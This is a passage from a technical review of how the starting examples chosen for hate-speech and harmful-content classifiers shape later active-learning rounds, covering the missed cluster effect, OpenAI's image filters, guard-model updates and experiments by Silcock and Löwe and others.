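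Li and colleagues conclude that specialised training had eroded DynaGuard's ability to follow a policy. Their evidence does not establish this, because they did not test the model from which DynaGuard was trained. Qwen3-4B also had an F1 of 26.9% with the full policy, compared with 56.6% for DynaGuard, so Qwen3-4B's higher rate may partly reflect a tendency to flag too little. But changing the order of the rules lowered DynaGuard's accuracy from 81.7% to 74.2%, which should not happen if its decisions were based on what the rules mean.

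OpenAI's results leave a similar doubt. *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) describes an internal test in which a model has to classify a text correctly under several policies at once. Safety training raised the larger model's score on this test from 32.5% to 46.3%, but raised its F1 on the 2022 dataset and ToxicChat by only 2.5 and 2.6 points. The measures are not directly comparable, but this is the pattern one would expect if the model had learned to apply OpenAI's own policies better than policies in general. OpenAI does not say whether the model had trained on the policies used in the internal test.

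In *UniGuard* (2026), adding policies from one benchmark's training set raised a small guard model's score on that benchmark from 64.78 to 70.26 but brought only minor gains on two others. Ghosh and colleagues had more success with financial and medical advice, which were not entirely new categories because NVIDIA's taxonomy already had one for "unauthorized advice". When they added dialogues about staying on topic to the training data, F1 rose from 0.722 to 0.748 on financial advice and from 0.895 to 0.941 on medical advice.

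In *SafePyramid*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) report the largest measured drop. They tested 15 models at three levels, asking each to list every rule that a conversation broke. In the first level, each rule stands alone. The second adds exceptions and conditions, and the third rewrites the rules in an invented framework with unfamiliar concepts. The best model, GPT-5.5, gave exactly the right list in 54.0% of cases at the first level, 35.3% at the second and 12.9% at the third.

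These figures understate the model's accuracy on a single rule. The policies average about 21 rules, so if errors were independent, 97% accuracy per rule would produce a perfect list about half the time, and 12.9% would correspond to roughly 91% per rule. The drop from 35.3% to 12.9% is still good evidence that familiarity helps, since the underlying structure of the rules stays the same. A company's new rule would probably cause a smaller drop, because real policies rarely use wholly invented concepts.

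A classifier can score lower on new policies for reasons other than unfamiliarity. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) separates image policies of the kinds used to train its own guard from policies held back for testing. An existing model, SafeGuard-VL-RL-7B, had an F1 of 62.5% on the first group and 39.5% on the second. Because the split is based on the training data of a different model, the held-back policies may just be harder.

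A classifier guided by a written policy can be more useful than one with fixed categories, even if it applies the policy imperfectly. *SafePro* (2026) compares safety classifiers on harmful instructions for professional work. Given a policy written for the task, gpt-oss-safeguard did much better than Qwen3Guard, which uses predefined categories. General-purpose models used as judges did better still, so broad knowledge may matter more than specialised safety training in such cases.

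Finally, a test set's labels reflect a particular definition of harm, whatever policy the model reads. Qwen3Guard has a "controversial" label for borderline cases, which a user can count as either unsafe or safe. When the Qwen team counted them as unsafe, the largest model's F1 was 91.4% on NVIDIA's original Aegis test and 68.8% on OpenAI's 2022 dataset. Counting them as safe lowered the same model's Aegis score to 76.0% and raised its OpenAI score to 81.3%. A developer who chose between the two settings using one of these benchmarks would therefore adopt the boundary drawn by its labellers.

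*CoPE* (2025), which describes another model that reads policies, notes that most public benchmarks do not disclose the guidelines their labellers followed. Developers therefore cannot give the model the policy behind the labels. OpenAI tested gpt-oss-safeguard on its 2022 dataset using its current policies, and had to adapt one of them because its rules had changed since people labelled the data.

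## How later rounds carry forward or correct the seed set

If the seed examples lack a subgroup, later rounds of labelling may never reach it, however the builder found those examples. Researchers call this the missed cluster effect. *DEUCE* (2025), a study of active learning from a cold start, credits Schütze, Velipasaoglu and Pedersen (2006) with first recognising it in text classification. They gave evidence that no general and efficient method removes this bias, although active learning can succeed in some situations. *Improving Active Learning Recall via Disjunctive Boolean Constraints* (Velipasaoglu, Schütze and Pedersen, 2007) reports that about a third of the relevant documents in a Reuters news collection were in missed clusters after 100 rounds.

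### Confident mistakes about unfamiliar harm

Whether later rounds correct a gap in the seed set depends heavily on how the classifier scores harmful posts unlike its training examples. Uncertainty sampling sends posts scored near 0.5 to labellers, which starts to close the gap, but neither uncertainty sampling nor top-score selection will pick posts scored near 0.

Lesci and Vlachos explain why scores near 0 are likely when the harmful class is rare. If the first labelled set has few harmful examples, the model learns a rough decision boundary and becomes overconfident that everything is harmless except items close to those examples. Its uncertain predictions are therefore for items similar to harm the builder has already found. Lesci and Vlachos expect this to be worse when the rare examples are scattered than when they are tightly clustered.

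High precision can hide how much of a category a classifier misses. On Reuters' category for war news, Velipasaoglu and colleagues started with five relevant and five irrelevant documents and ran 200 rounds of uncertainty sampling. The classifier reached 83% precision but only 54% recall. A classifier trained on all the labelled documents reached 77% recall, so the choice of training documents accounted for about half of the shortfall from perfect recall.

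### Three rounds with two subgroups

Suppose 100,000 posts include 600 that attack Muslims and 400 that attack Hindus. The seed set contains attacks on Muslims and a mix of harmless posts, but no attacks on Hindus. In each round, the builder labels 100 posts drawn at random from those the classifier scores between 0.4 and 0.6.

| Round | Posts in the uncertain range | Attacks on Muslims in the range | Attacks on Hindus in the range | Expected attacks on Muslims in the batch | Expected attacks on Hindus in the batch |
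|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 | 120 | 8 | 6 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 1,500 | 120 | 4 | 8 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 100 | 2 | 10 | 0.2 |

The first batch will probably contain no attacks on Hindus, but it may well contain harmless posts about Hindu festivals or temples. Training on these harmless posts can lower the scores of other posts that mention Hindus, including hateful ones. By the third round, only two of the 400 attacks on Hindus are still in the uncertain range.

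The figures in the second and third rows apply only if the earlier batches contained no attacks on Hindus. The chance that all three batches contain none is 0.996¹⁰⁰ × 0.9973¹⁰⁰ × 0.998¹⁰⁰, or about 42%. After three batches, the labellers would have found about 24 more attacks on Muslims. If the builder had labelled 300 random posts instead, the chance of finding no attacks on Hindus would have been 30%, but the labellers would have found only about two attacks on Muslims.

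Top-score selection would probably find even fewer attacks on Hindus, because the highest scores go to posts that most resemble the seed examples. But if a batch includes one such attack by chance, the next model may score similar posts higher, and later batches may then include more of them.

### What a random share of the budget buys

If a subgroup makes up a share r of all items, the chance that n random items include at least one example of it is:

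1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

| Share of all items (r) | 100 random items | 1,000 random items | 10,000 random items | Items needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 33% | 98% | Nearly 100% | About 750 |
| 0.1% | 10% | 63% | Nearly 100% | About 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 1% | 10% | 63% | About 30,000 |

The last column is roughly 3 ÷ r. Suppose the builder in the example has 1,000 labels and uses 100 of them on random posts. Those 100 posts have a one in three chance of including an attack on Hindus, but only a 1% chance of including an example of a subgroup that makes up 0.01% of posts. They would contain about one hateful post of any kind, whereas uncertainty sampling would have found six to ten, so the builder gives up between five and nine examples of familiar hate.

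One example of an attack on Hindus is too little to train on, but a builder who notices it can search for more. The formula assumes that labellers recognise the harm. If they recognise only half of such posts, the builder needs about twice as many random items for the same chance of finding one.

Labelling only random items takes far more work. Tonneau and colleagues had three people label each of their random tweets. On average, 0.7% of the tweets were hateful, so finding each hateful tweet took roughly 430 judgements.

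### Having people search for examples

In *Toward optimal allocation of human resources for active learning*, Attenberg and Provost (2009) studied classifiers that keep advertisements off web pages containing hate speech or pornography. Depending on the category, between one page in 10,000 and one in 10 million was objectionable.

Attenberg and Provost observed the missed cluster effect in an experiment on newsgroup posts in which science was the rare class, outnumbered about 80 to 1. Uncertainty sampling improved the classifier quickly and then stalled. They tracked the score of every science post and found groups that the classifier kept rating as probably not science throughout the plateau. Improvement resumed only after the loop had used up the posts with less certain scores, which was possible because the collection was small and fixed. A builder with hundreds of millions of unlabelled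 items will run out of money long before reaching that point.

They also tried choosing posts on which several models disagreed. This had much the same problem, because all the models lacked examples from the same parts of the rare class.

In Attenberg and Provost's simulations, asking people to search for examples of each class worked much better than asking them to label examples. On the newsgroup data, searching was worthwhile until finding an example cost about eight times as much as labelling one. In their own work, they paid only about twice as much. But the simulation drew random examples from each class, whereas people using a search engine find only the examples they think to look for. Attenberg and Provost acknowledge that this could make their results too optimistic, and they suggest steering searchers away from harm that the model already detects. In their experience, fixed filters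 such as lists of phrases bias the data much more than human searchers do.

A program can do some of this searching. After 50 rounds of ordinary active learning, Velipasaoglu and colleagues had a program find ten words that were unusually common in the labelled documents, then restricted selection to documents containing at least one of them. Recall on war news rose from 54% to about 69%. The average relative gain over 43 categories was only 5.1%, and the smallest categories did not benefit.

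Lesci and Vlachos's method, AnchorAL, uses similarity instead of shared words. In each round it takes ten varied labelled examples from each class, retrieves the 50 unlabelled texts closest to each, and applies the selection rule only to those texts. In their tests on four text classification tasks, it found more examples of the rare classes than competing methods. But both methods start from labelled examples, so they can still miss a subgroup that shares neither words nor close neighbours with those examples.

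### The DALL·E 2 image filter

In 2022, OpenAI built a filter to remove violent and sexual images from the training data of its image generator DALL·E 2. It wrote a specification for each category, gathered a few hundred positive and negative examples, and improved the classifiers through active learning. OpenAI had used this approach for an earlier image generator. *GLIDE* (2021) describes how that search for violent images began with using CLIP to find images that matched terms such as "weapon" and "violence".

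For DALL·E 2, OpenAI chose further images in two ways. In one, people labelled images that the current classifier flagged at a threshold that gave nearly 100% recall and many false alarms. Most of these images were harmless, so labelling them taught the classifier to raise fewer false alarms. OpenAI notes that this does not help find harmful images the classifier misses. The high recall figure does not show that such images are rare, because OpenAI could measure recall only on images whose labels it knew.

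To find images its classifier missed, OpenAI trained hundreds of versions of the classifier, each on a different part of the labelled data, and tested each version on the rest. This identified harmful images that the classifier tended to score as harmless when they were left out of its training data. OpenAI then searched its unlabelled images for the nearest neighbours of those images and sent the results to labellers.

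Unlike uncertainty sampling, this search can find harmful images that the classifier confidently scores as harmless. But each search starts from a harmful image that OpenAI already has. Suppose the seed set contains shootings but no cruelty to animals. A search that starts from a dark photograph of a shooting that the classifier missed will mostly find other dark photographs of shootings, and will find animal cruelty only if such an image happens to be nearby. Another search could then start from that image, so repeated searches can spread outwards from the seed set.

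The hate symbol filter in *GLIDE* started from an even narrower seed set. A keyword search of the training data found very few relevant images, so the developers used a web search engine to collect pictures of two symbols, the swastika and the Confederate flag. Active learning then found more harmless examples near the decision boundary but no new harmful ones. This may be because the data contained few hate symbols, and does not prove that the classifier was missing them. The developers expected the classifier to have "a strong American and Western bias" and thought other hate symbols had probably stayed in the data, but they did not measure how many.

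The violence filter in *GLIDE* missed no violent images in a separate batch of 1,024, but a test that small is weak evidence that the filter catches every kind of violent image. If one image in 1,000 was violent, a random batch of that size would contain about one violent image and would probably miss a whole subgroup.

The DALL·E 2 filter also removed images of women and men unevenly, reducing the frequency of "woman" in captions by 14% and "man" by 6%. When prompted with "a ceo", a model trained on filtered data produced almost exclusively images of men, while a model trained on unfiltered data produced a smaller majority of men. OpenAI suggests that the original data may show women in sexualised contexts more often, or that the classifiers may be biased because of how OpenAI implemented them or defined the categories. Caption counts cannot distinguish between these explanations, so OpenAI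 would need to have people label a sample of the removed images and compare the false positive rates for men and women.

OpenAI compensated by giving some of the remaining images more weight. It trained another classifier to estimate whether an image came from the unfiltered or the filtered dataset, and used the weight:

w(image) = P(unfiltered | image) ÷ P(filtered | image)

An image with an estimated 0.8 probability of coming from the unfiltered data gets a weight of 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4. This weighting reduced the changes in the frequency of "woman" and "man" to about 1%. It rebalanced the generator's training data but did not correct the filter, and no weight can restore a kind of image that the filter has removed completely.

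OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) describes a different remedy for the next generator. OpenAI relaxed the broad filters for sexual and violent images and added narrower ones for particularly important subcategories, which enlarged the training set and reduced the bias against generating women. The company again gave both sexualised source images and a biased classifier as possible causes of the original problem.

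### Rules, test sets and self-labelled data

Early examples also influence the rules that people or models apply to later ones. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard model at the Chinese company Sangfor Technologies that was updated over six rounds. When the company's security team confirms a new category of harm, it supplies a description and at least 30 examples, which language models use to write about 4,000 harmful and harmless training examples. Another part of the system turns the description into a rule for checking the labels and saves that rule for later rounds.

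Reusing the same description keeps labels consistent, but it also preserves any mistakes in it. If the team's first examples of gambling all concern casino games and its description follows them too closely, the generator may omit sports betting and the checker may reject examples of it. More synthetic data would not expose the omission, because the generator and the checker rely on the same description.

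Human labellers can inherit boundaries from earlier datasets in a similar way. Before labelling random tweets, Tonneau and colleagues' annotators practised on sets of 100 posts from existing hate speech datasets until their agreement reached 0.7 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Detailed written guidelines defined hate for them, but they practised applying those guidelines to the kinds of posts that earlier researchers had collected.

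Test sets can also share the seed set's gaps, for example when both come from the same keyword list. Attenberg and Provost call this problem "particularly insidious". When Tonneau and colleagues tested public classifiers, average precision (AUPRC) was 40% on academic datasets and 9.4% on random tweets. Blind spots shared by the training and test data could explain part of this difference, but random tweets also contain much less hate, which lowers AUPRC by itself.

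A classifier can also control which examples enter its successor's training data. *SafeVision* (2025), which presents a guard model for images, first trained a smaller classifier on a hand-collected set covering ten unsafe categories, then used it to filter a public collection of about 400 million images. Four larger models checked whether each selected image fitted its category, and *SafeVision* kept only the images that all four accepted.

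The larger models can remove the first classifier's false alarms, but they cannot recover harmful images that it missed. Requiring all four to agree produces cleaner labels but may also exclude unusual examples, leaving the set less varied. If each model recognises half of the images in an unfamiliar subgroup and their errors are independent, only about 6% will pass.

Sangfor's guard model influences its successors more directly. Each new version starts from the old one's weights, and the old version is also used to identify which new training examples are difficult. This need not reinforce its mistakes, because the labels come from elsewhere and the system shifts the training data towards the kind of error the old version makes. Using the old version to label which examples are harmful would be riskier.

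### Diluting, relabelling or deleting the seed set

Adding more data makes the seed set a smaller share of the total, but does not undo its influence on which examples the builder added. In Silcock and Löwe's experiments, the seed set ended up as only about 9% of the labelled data. They also retrained the classifier from its original pretrained weights in every round, so old weights could not carry a bias forward. The bias still persisted on one of their two datasets under most selection rules.

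Early choices may matter less when every class is common and the builder labels a large part of the data. Chandra, Desai and colleagues (2020), in *On Initial Pools for Deep Active Learning*, found no conclusive long-run advantage for carefully chosen starting sets over random ones on standard image benchmarks. But they labeled 10% of the data at the start and another 10% in each round, and they did not deliberately omit a subgroup. A builder looking for rare harm in millions of posts can label only a far smaller share.

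Relabelling works when the examples are useful but their labels are wrong. For DALL·E 3, OpenAI built a classifier to detect "racy" images, which contain nudity or sexual content. It first labelled each image by whether a text moderation service had flagged its prompt. Some labels were wrong because a flagged prompt could produce a harmless image. OpenAI then relabelled the images using scores from a Microsoft image classifier, and set the threshold after people had checked 1,024 images. On one test set, the false positive rate fell from 16.9% to 9.6% while recall barely changed. On 64 difficult racy images, the number detected rose from 7 to 24.

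Correcting the labels brought a large improvement, though the new labels may contain the Microsoft classifier's own errors. Relabelling also cannot add missing examples, so the builder in the invented case would still have no examples of attacks on Hindus.

Deleting the seed set removes its false signals from training. This may help if its text or definitions no longer suit the task, as Markov and colleagues suspected of academic data. But the examples that earlier models selected remain. The builder in the example would still have the 300 posts from the three batches, including about 24 attacks on Muslims and quite possibly none on Hindus. Deletion could even create a gap if the seed set held the only examples of some other harm. The labelling rules and the test set would also stay the same unless the builder revised them separately.

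Filling a gap requires examples that reach the builder by some route other than the classifier's harm scores. At Sangfor, missing categories come to light mainly through customers, such as a bank that noticed the guard model passing requests for help with gambling. Ming and colleagues also calculate how unfamiliar each conversation is. They turn it into an embedding and take its average distance from the ten most similar training examples:

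novelty(x) = (1 ÷ 10) × [sum over the ten nearest training examples x′ of (1 − cosine similarity of x and x′)]

The system keeps conversations whose novelty scores are above the 99th percentile for the training data, groups similar ones, and sends a group to human reviewers once it has at least 30 members. This can expose a missed cluster even if the guard model confidently rates every conversation in it as harmless. It will not catch harm that closely resembles harmless training examples, because the novelty score will be low. It is also slow for very rare harms. If one conversation in 100,000 belongs to a new category, collecting 30 takes about three million conversations, even if the system catches every one.

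Ming and colleagues report that the system handled 14 of 15 new threats over two months without engineers having to step in. Sangfor had already identified all 15 threats, so the success rate does not include harms that its staff, its customers and the novelty score all missed.

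## Experiments on whether early seed choices stay locked in

In October 2026, Silcock and Löwe tested for lock-in directly by omitting hate against some religious groups from the seed set and measuring how much of it the final classifier detected. Earlier studies mostly compared seed sets without omitting a known subgroup, and several found that the choice of seed set made little difference.

### A seed set with hate against only one religion

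Silcock and Löwe used 39,488 social media comments that annotators had already rated. The target class, hate speech directed at a religious group, made up 1.34% of the comments. The seed set held 50 hateful comments about Muslims and 50 random comments from outside the target class. The training pool also contained 240 hateful comments about Jews, Christians, Hindus and other groups, none of which appeared in the seed set.

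In each of ten rounds, a selection rule picked 100 comments, and their labels were then revealed. The classifier was DistilRoBERTa, a small pretrained language model. The table gives averages over 25 runs. DAL stands for discriminative active learning.

| Selection method | How it chooses comments | F1 | Recall, hate against Muslims | Recall, hate against omitted groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | By chance | 0.13 | 49% | 17% |
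| Least confidence | Score closest to 0.5 | 0.06 | 10% | 2% |
| BALD | Repeated predictions disagree | 0.10 | 23% | 9% |
| Core-Set | Far from the nearest labelled comment | 0.10 | 30% | 16% |
| BADGE | Uncertain and varied | 0.12 | 22% | 10% |
| CAL | Scored differently from similar labelled comments | 0.12 | 20% | 14% |
| DAL | Unlike the labelled set as a whole | 0.16 | 53% | 55% |
| Balanced DAL, version 1 | DAL, half from comments predicted hateful | 0.18 | 34% | 37% |
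| Balanced DAL, version 2 | DAL, from equal pools of both predictions | 0.14 | 29% | 12% |

The final classifier from least-confidence sampling, the usual form of uncertainty sampling, detected 2% of the hate against the omitted groups. The final classifier from DAL detected 55%, and its F1 was not significantly lower than the best in the table. The test set contained 63 such comments, so the classifiers detected about one and about 35 of them, respectively.

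DAL's recall on the omitted groups was three times that of random sampling, while its recall on hate against Muslims was only slightly higher, at 53% compared with 49%. DAL therefore did not get this result just by flagging more of everything, which is good evidence that later rounds can correct a gap in the seed set.

The 2% figure is weaker evidence of lock-in than it looks, because least-confidence sampling evidently works poorly on this task whatever the seed set contains. It also missed 90% of the hate against Muslims, the one group the seed set covered, and it found only 5% of the target class when Silcock and Löwe started from a seed set drawn from all the religions.

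Over ten rounds, the classifier selected 69 comments from the target class, and about 27 of them (39%) attacked the omitted groups. A random selection of 1,000 comments would contain about eight such comments, so the classifier didn't fail simply because it never reached those groups. Silcock and Löwe attribute the failure to the classifier's confidence that hate against the omitted groups was harmless. That fits the low share of these comments among those selected, since they made up 64% of the target comments left in the pool. But it doesn't explain why a classifier with three times as many examples of such hate recognised less of it than one trained on random comments.

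Random sampling shows the seed set's effect more clearly, because it selects examples without using the classifier. Switching from a seed set that covered all the religions to one that covered only Muslims lowered overall recall from 35% to 31%. Average recall across the eight religious groups fell further, from 30% to 20%. That average is rough, because it gives the single test comment about Mormons as much weight as all 47 about Muslims.

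Precision stayed below 0.2 for every method, so none of these classifiers would be much use without human review. DAL's F1 and recall imply a precision of about 9%, or around ten false alarms for each correct flag. The groups are also too small to compare, with 26 test comments about Jews and three about Hindus. A comment that attacked both Muslims and Jews counted as hate against Jews, so some "omitted" comments may have closely resembled the seed examples.

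### How discriminative active learning chooses examples

DAL turns the choice of examples into a second classification problem. In each round, it works as follows:

1. The current classifier turns every comment x into a list of numbers, z(x), which is the input to its final layer.
2. A second model, the discriminator, learns to tell labelled comments from unlabelled ones using z(x). It does not use the harm labels or the harm scores.
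3. DAL takes the five comments with the highest P(unlabelled | z(x)), which are those least like anything that people have labelled.
4. It treats those five as labelled, trains a new discriminator from scratch and picks five more.
5. After 20 repetitions it has a batch of 100, which goes to the labellers.

The repetition in step 4 keeps the batch varied. If the first five comments are all about Hindu temples, the next discriminator will rate other comments about Hindu temples as less unusual.

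A hateful comment that the classifier confidently scores as harmless can therefore still reach the labellers if it looks unfamiliar. Over ten rounds, DAL selected 101 comments from the target class, and 94 of them attacked omitted groups.

This reasoning doesn't fully account for DAL's success. Core-Set also selects comments far from the labelled ones and ignores the harm scores, yet its recall on the omitted groups was about the same as random sampling's. Silcock and Löwe say that their experiments do not explain the difference. About 10% of DAL's selections also belonged to the target class, compared with 1.2% of the remaining pool, which is odd because most unfamiliar comments should be harmless. Until someone explains these results, a builder can't be sure that DAL would work as well on other text.

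The balanced versions drew partly on comments the classifier predicted to be hateful, in order to find more of the target class. This brought back some of the dependence on the classifier that DAL avoids, and both versions recovered less of the omitted groups.

### The same test with news articles

Silcock and Löwe repeated the experiment with news articles. They combined world news and sport into one target class, reduced it to 1% of the articles, and used only world news in the seed set. The final classifiers from all eight active learning methods found between 86% and 91% of the sports articles, compared with 56% for random sampling. Least-confidence sampling had the highest F1, at 0.73. DAL scored lower, at 0.63, because it used more of the budget on unfamiliar articles outside the target class. It found 83 target articles, while least-confidence sampling found 219.

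So the same model, budget and kind of gap led to opposite results. Silcock and Löwe suggest that the classifier's precision during the loop explains the difference. On the news data, 50% to 60% of the unlabelled articles that the classifier assigned to the target class belonged there, and a few labelled sports articles were enough for it to learn the rest. On the hate speech data, the figure was around 10%. Two datasets can't establish this explanation, but a builder can still use it by having labellers check a sample of the classifier's positive predictions in any round. If most are wrong, uncertainty sampling is risky.

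### Studies in which the seed set mattered little

The largest study comes from law, where firms train classifiers to find relevant or confidential documents. Mahoney, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluation of Seed Set Selection Approaches and Active Learning Strategies*, trained 114,933 models on documents from four legal cases. Lawyers had already labelled every document, and the share in the target class ranged from 3.6% to 38.6%. Each run started with 500 documents chosen at random, by keyword or from clusters of similar documents. A selection rule then added 250 documents per round.

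They measured how much of the collection people would have to review to find 75% of the target documents:

review share = (documents labelled so far + documents above the cut-off score) ÷ all documents

In their worked example, 3,000 labelled documents and 82,206 above the cut-off, out of 308,621, give 27.6%.

The choice of seed set usually had only a modest effect, which shrank as the rounds went on. Top-score selection was the most sensitive to this choice. The seed set also mattered more in the case where only 3.6% of documents were targets. There, keyword and cluster seed sets did better than random ones in the early rounds. The keyword seed sets contained about 33 target documents, compared with 18 in the random one, so much of their advantage may have come from starting with more targets.

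All but one of these keyword lists were broad, however. In the 3.6% case, the lawyers' list had 4,211 keywords and matched 94% of all the documents, so a seed set drawn from those matches was unlikely to miss any large part of the target class. The one narrow list, with 23 keywords, missed two thirds of the target documents, but prevalence in that case was 38.6%, and almost any rule would soon have found the rest. Mahoney and colleagues therefore never tested a narrow keyword search on a rare class, which is what most people who build a safety classifier have to work with.

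Prabhu, Dognin and Singh (2019), in *Sampling Bias in Deep Active Classification*, tested whether uncertainty sampling selects different texts when it starts from different seed sets. They ran it from several random seed sets on eight large text datasets and measured how much the selected texts overlapped, excluding the seed sets. They compared FastText, a small neural network, with Naive Bayes, a simpler model based on word frequencies. The table shows results for five of the datasets. Overlap by chance would be below 4%.

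| Dataset | FastText, same seed set | FastText, different seed sets | Naive Bayes, different seed sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| DBPedia | 81% | 80% | 80% |
| Yahoo Answers | 74% | 69% | 90% |
| Yelp, five ratings | 72% | 68% | 14% |
| Yelp, two ratings | 44% | 43% | 16% |
| Amazon, two ratings | 49% | 48% | 15% |

FastText's selections varied somewhat between runs even with the same seed set, because its training is partly random. Changing the seed set increased this variation only slightly. Naive Bayes selected identical texts from the same seed set, but on the Yelp data and the two-rating Amazon data, its selections from different seed sets had little in common. Margatina and Aletras cite this study as showing that the seed set had no effect for any of the methods considered, which overlooks the Naive Bayes results.

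The FastText result suggests that chance differences between random seed sets matter little. But the classes in these datasets were all equally common, so random seed sets were unlikely to omit any large kind of text. The selected samples also contained from about 23,000 to nearly 600,000 texts, so early differences could fade as more labels were added.

In *Is More Data Better?*, Kirk, Vidgen and Hale (2022) studied abuse detection, which is closer to safety classification. They built pools of 20,000 items from the Wikipedia attack comments and the Founta tweets, with 50%, 10% or 5% of the items abusive. On the Wikipedia pools, they compared seed sets of 20 comments chosen at random with seed sets of the same size chosen using a list of 652 keywords. The two kinds worked equally well at 50% abuse. At 10%, a third of the runs from random seed sets failed, and at 5% all of them did, because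 the seed set didn't include both abusive and non-abusive comments.

These failures are a better example of the cold-start problem than of lock-in. If 10% of comments are abusive, a random sample of 20 has a 12% chance (0.90²⁰) of containing no abuse. At 5%, the chance is 36% (0.95²⁰). With only three runs per setting, the complete failure at 5% was partly bad luck. A random seed set of 200 would almost certainly have included some abuse.

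The keyword rule missed 72% of the abusive Wikipedia comments, so its seed sets presumably over-represented explicit insults. Active learning that started from these sets still worked well. When 5% of the comments were abusive, least-confidence sampling with a small language model reached an F1 of 0.855, averaged over the abusive and harmless classes, with at most 2,000 labels, compared with 0.807 for the same model trained on all 20,000 comments. Kirk and colleagues warn that the abuse in both datasets is mostly explicit, which would make a bias towards explicit abuse hard to notice.

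Liat Ein-Dor and colleagues reported a similar result in a 2020 study of active learning with BERT. According to Silcock and Löwe, Ein-Dor's team drew their seed set from a keyword query and found that active learning then improved recall most. But they measured recall on the whole target class, so active learning could have raised it by finding what the query had missed or more of what it already covered.

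Uncertainty sampling can work even when positive examples are extremely rare. *On the Importance of Adaptive Data Collection for Extremely Imbalanced Pairwise Tasks* (Mussmann, Jia and Liang, 2020) tested it on tasks such as finding pairs of questions that mean the same thing. The seed set was strongly biased because it contained only the 2,048 pairs whose embeddings were most alike, but uncertainty sampling still greatly outperformed non-adaptive methods. Each batch was 50% larger than the one before, so the full process used more than 200,000 labels on the larger task, which few builders can afford for one rare harm.

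### Racial gaps from 150 starting pools

*Interpretable Active Learning* (Phillips, Chang and Friedler, 2017) found that an early disparity can last. The researchers used records of 6,172 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, to train a model to predict who would be arrested again within two years. They drew 150 random starting pools of 400 people each. Starting with each pool, they used uncertainty sampling to add 1,500 more people, one at a time.

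For each racial group, they measured how often the model was confident compared with everyone else:

uncertainty bias = 1 − P(confident | in the group) ÷ P(confident | not in the group)

A prediction counted as confident if its certainty was at or above the median. If 40% of predictions for one group are confident, compared with 50% for everyone else, the uncertainty bias is 1 − 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.2.

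Loops that started from a more biased pool tended to end with more bias. The starting bias accounted for about 26% of the variation in the final bias for Black people, 24% for white people and 12% for Hispanic people. So the starting pool had a lasting influence, but most of the variation within each group had other causes. Black people also ended with more uncertainty than the other groups whichever pool the loop started from, even though they were the largest group in the data. The choice of pool is therefore unlikely to explain that gap.

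Phillips and colleagues conclude that researchers should correct biases in the starting data before they use active learning. The advice is sensible, but the experiment lacks a comparison with random sampling. The starting pool still made up 21% of the final training data, so some of its influence would probably have remained under any selection rule. The experiment also measures the model's confidence, not its error rate. A classifier could label all hate against Hindus as harmless with no uncertainty, and its recall for that subgroup would be zero.

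An artificial example in the same study shows how uncertainty sampling can succeed. The data formed four clusters at the corners of a square, and the starting pool contained points from only two opposite corners. The other two clusters lay close to the model's boundary between the labelled ones, so its predictions for them were uncertain. Uncertainty sampling soon selected points from both, and the predictions became less uncertain.

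### People who write examples to fool the classifier

A builder can also ask people to invent examples that the classifier gets wrong. In *Learning from the Worst*, Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues (2020) began with a hate classifier trained on 468,928 examples from 11 public datasets, including those of Davidson, Founta and Waseem. Twenty trained annotators then tried to fool it by entering hateful sentences they hoped it would pass and harmless ones they hoped it would flag. They immediately saw how it classified each one. After each round of about 10,000 entries, the researchers trained a new classifier for the annotators to attack.

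From the second round on, half the entries were small edits that reversed a label, such as changing the target of an insult from "black people" to "the local council". Such pairs help keep a classifier from treating identity words as signs of hate in themselves. In the last two rounds, annotators also looked at real hateful websites for ideas, and in the final round each focused on one target group.

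The share of entries that fooled the classifier fell from 54.7% in the first round to 27.7% in the fourth. Most of the improvement was in false alarms. The share of harmless entries that the classifier flagged fell from 64.6% to 23.7%, while the share of hateful entries that it missed fell from 49.2% to 31.7%. The annotators were also becoming more skilled, so these figures probably understate the progress. The classifiers still missed 46.4% of subtle hate on average.

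The study also provides rare evidence on whether a builder should keep the original seed data. The table shows F1 scores on each round's test entries, as percentages averaged over both classes.

| Training data | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public datasets only | 44.8 | 54.4 | 66.1 | 60.9 |
| Round 1 only | 92.2 | 62.9 | 47.7 | 52.4 |
| Public datasets and round 1 | 88.8 | 66.2 | 67.2 | 63.4 |
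| Round 2 only | 80.7 | 76.5 | 77.4 | 74.9 |
| Public datasets, rounds 1 and 2 | 91.1 | 74.7 | 74.7 | 71.6 |
| The same, with new entries repeated | 91.4 | 77.1 | 77.0 | 74.8 |

After one round, adding the public data to the round 1 entries still raised F1 on the round 4 test from 52.4 to 63.4. After two rounds, the public data no longer helped on the later tests. A classifier trained only on the round 2 data, about 8,000 entries, did better than one also trained on the public data and round 1. Vidgen and colleagues closed this gap by repeating each round 1 entry five times and each round 2 entry a hundred times, which cut the public data's share of the training examples from about 97% to 36%.

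This fits Markov and colleagues' suspicion that academic data helps at the cold start but may do harm later. However, the comparison removes round 1 along with the public data, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the public data. The test entries also follow the new annotators' definition of hate, which puts the older datasets at a disadvantage.

Accuracy on HateCheck rose from 60% for the first classifier to 95% for the last. The rise partly reflects training on similar material, because annotators in round 2 worked from a list of known weaknesses, many of which HateCheck also tests.

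Since people choose what to write, this method can reach a subgroup that the classifier scores near zero. The annotators had a list of 29 identities to consider, which is a safeguard against gaps, but they also brought their own habits. In round 2, the classifier performed substantially worse when Vidgen and colleagues tested it on entries by annotators whose work was not in the training data. Vidgen and colleagues also report results by type of hate and not by target, so we can't tell whether the classifier's performance on groups that the public datasets had neglected caught up with its performance on others. Nobody ran ordinary active learning with the same number of labels for comparison.

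### How the results fit together

| Study | Prevalence | Seed set | Selection | Model | Measure | Effect of the seed set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silcock and Löwe, hate | 1.3% | One religion or all | Random and eight active methods | DistilRoBERTa | F1, recall on omitted groups | Lasting gap with most methods, none with DAL |
| Silcock and Löwe, news | 1% | One of two topics | The same | DistilRoBERTa | The same | Little with any active method |
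| Mahoney and colleagues | 3.6% to 39% | Random, keyword or cluster | Six rules | Logistic regression | Review needed for 75% recall | Small, except at 3.6% or with top-score selection |
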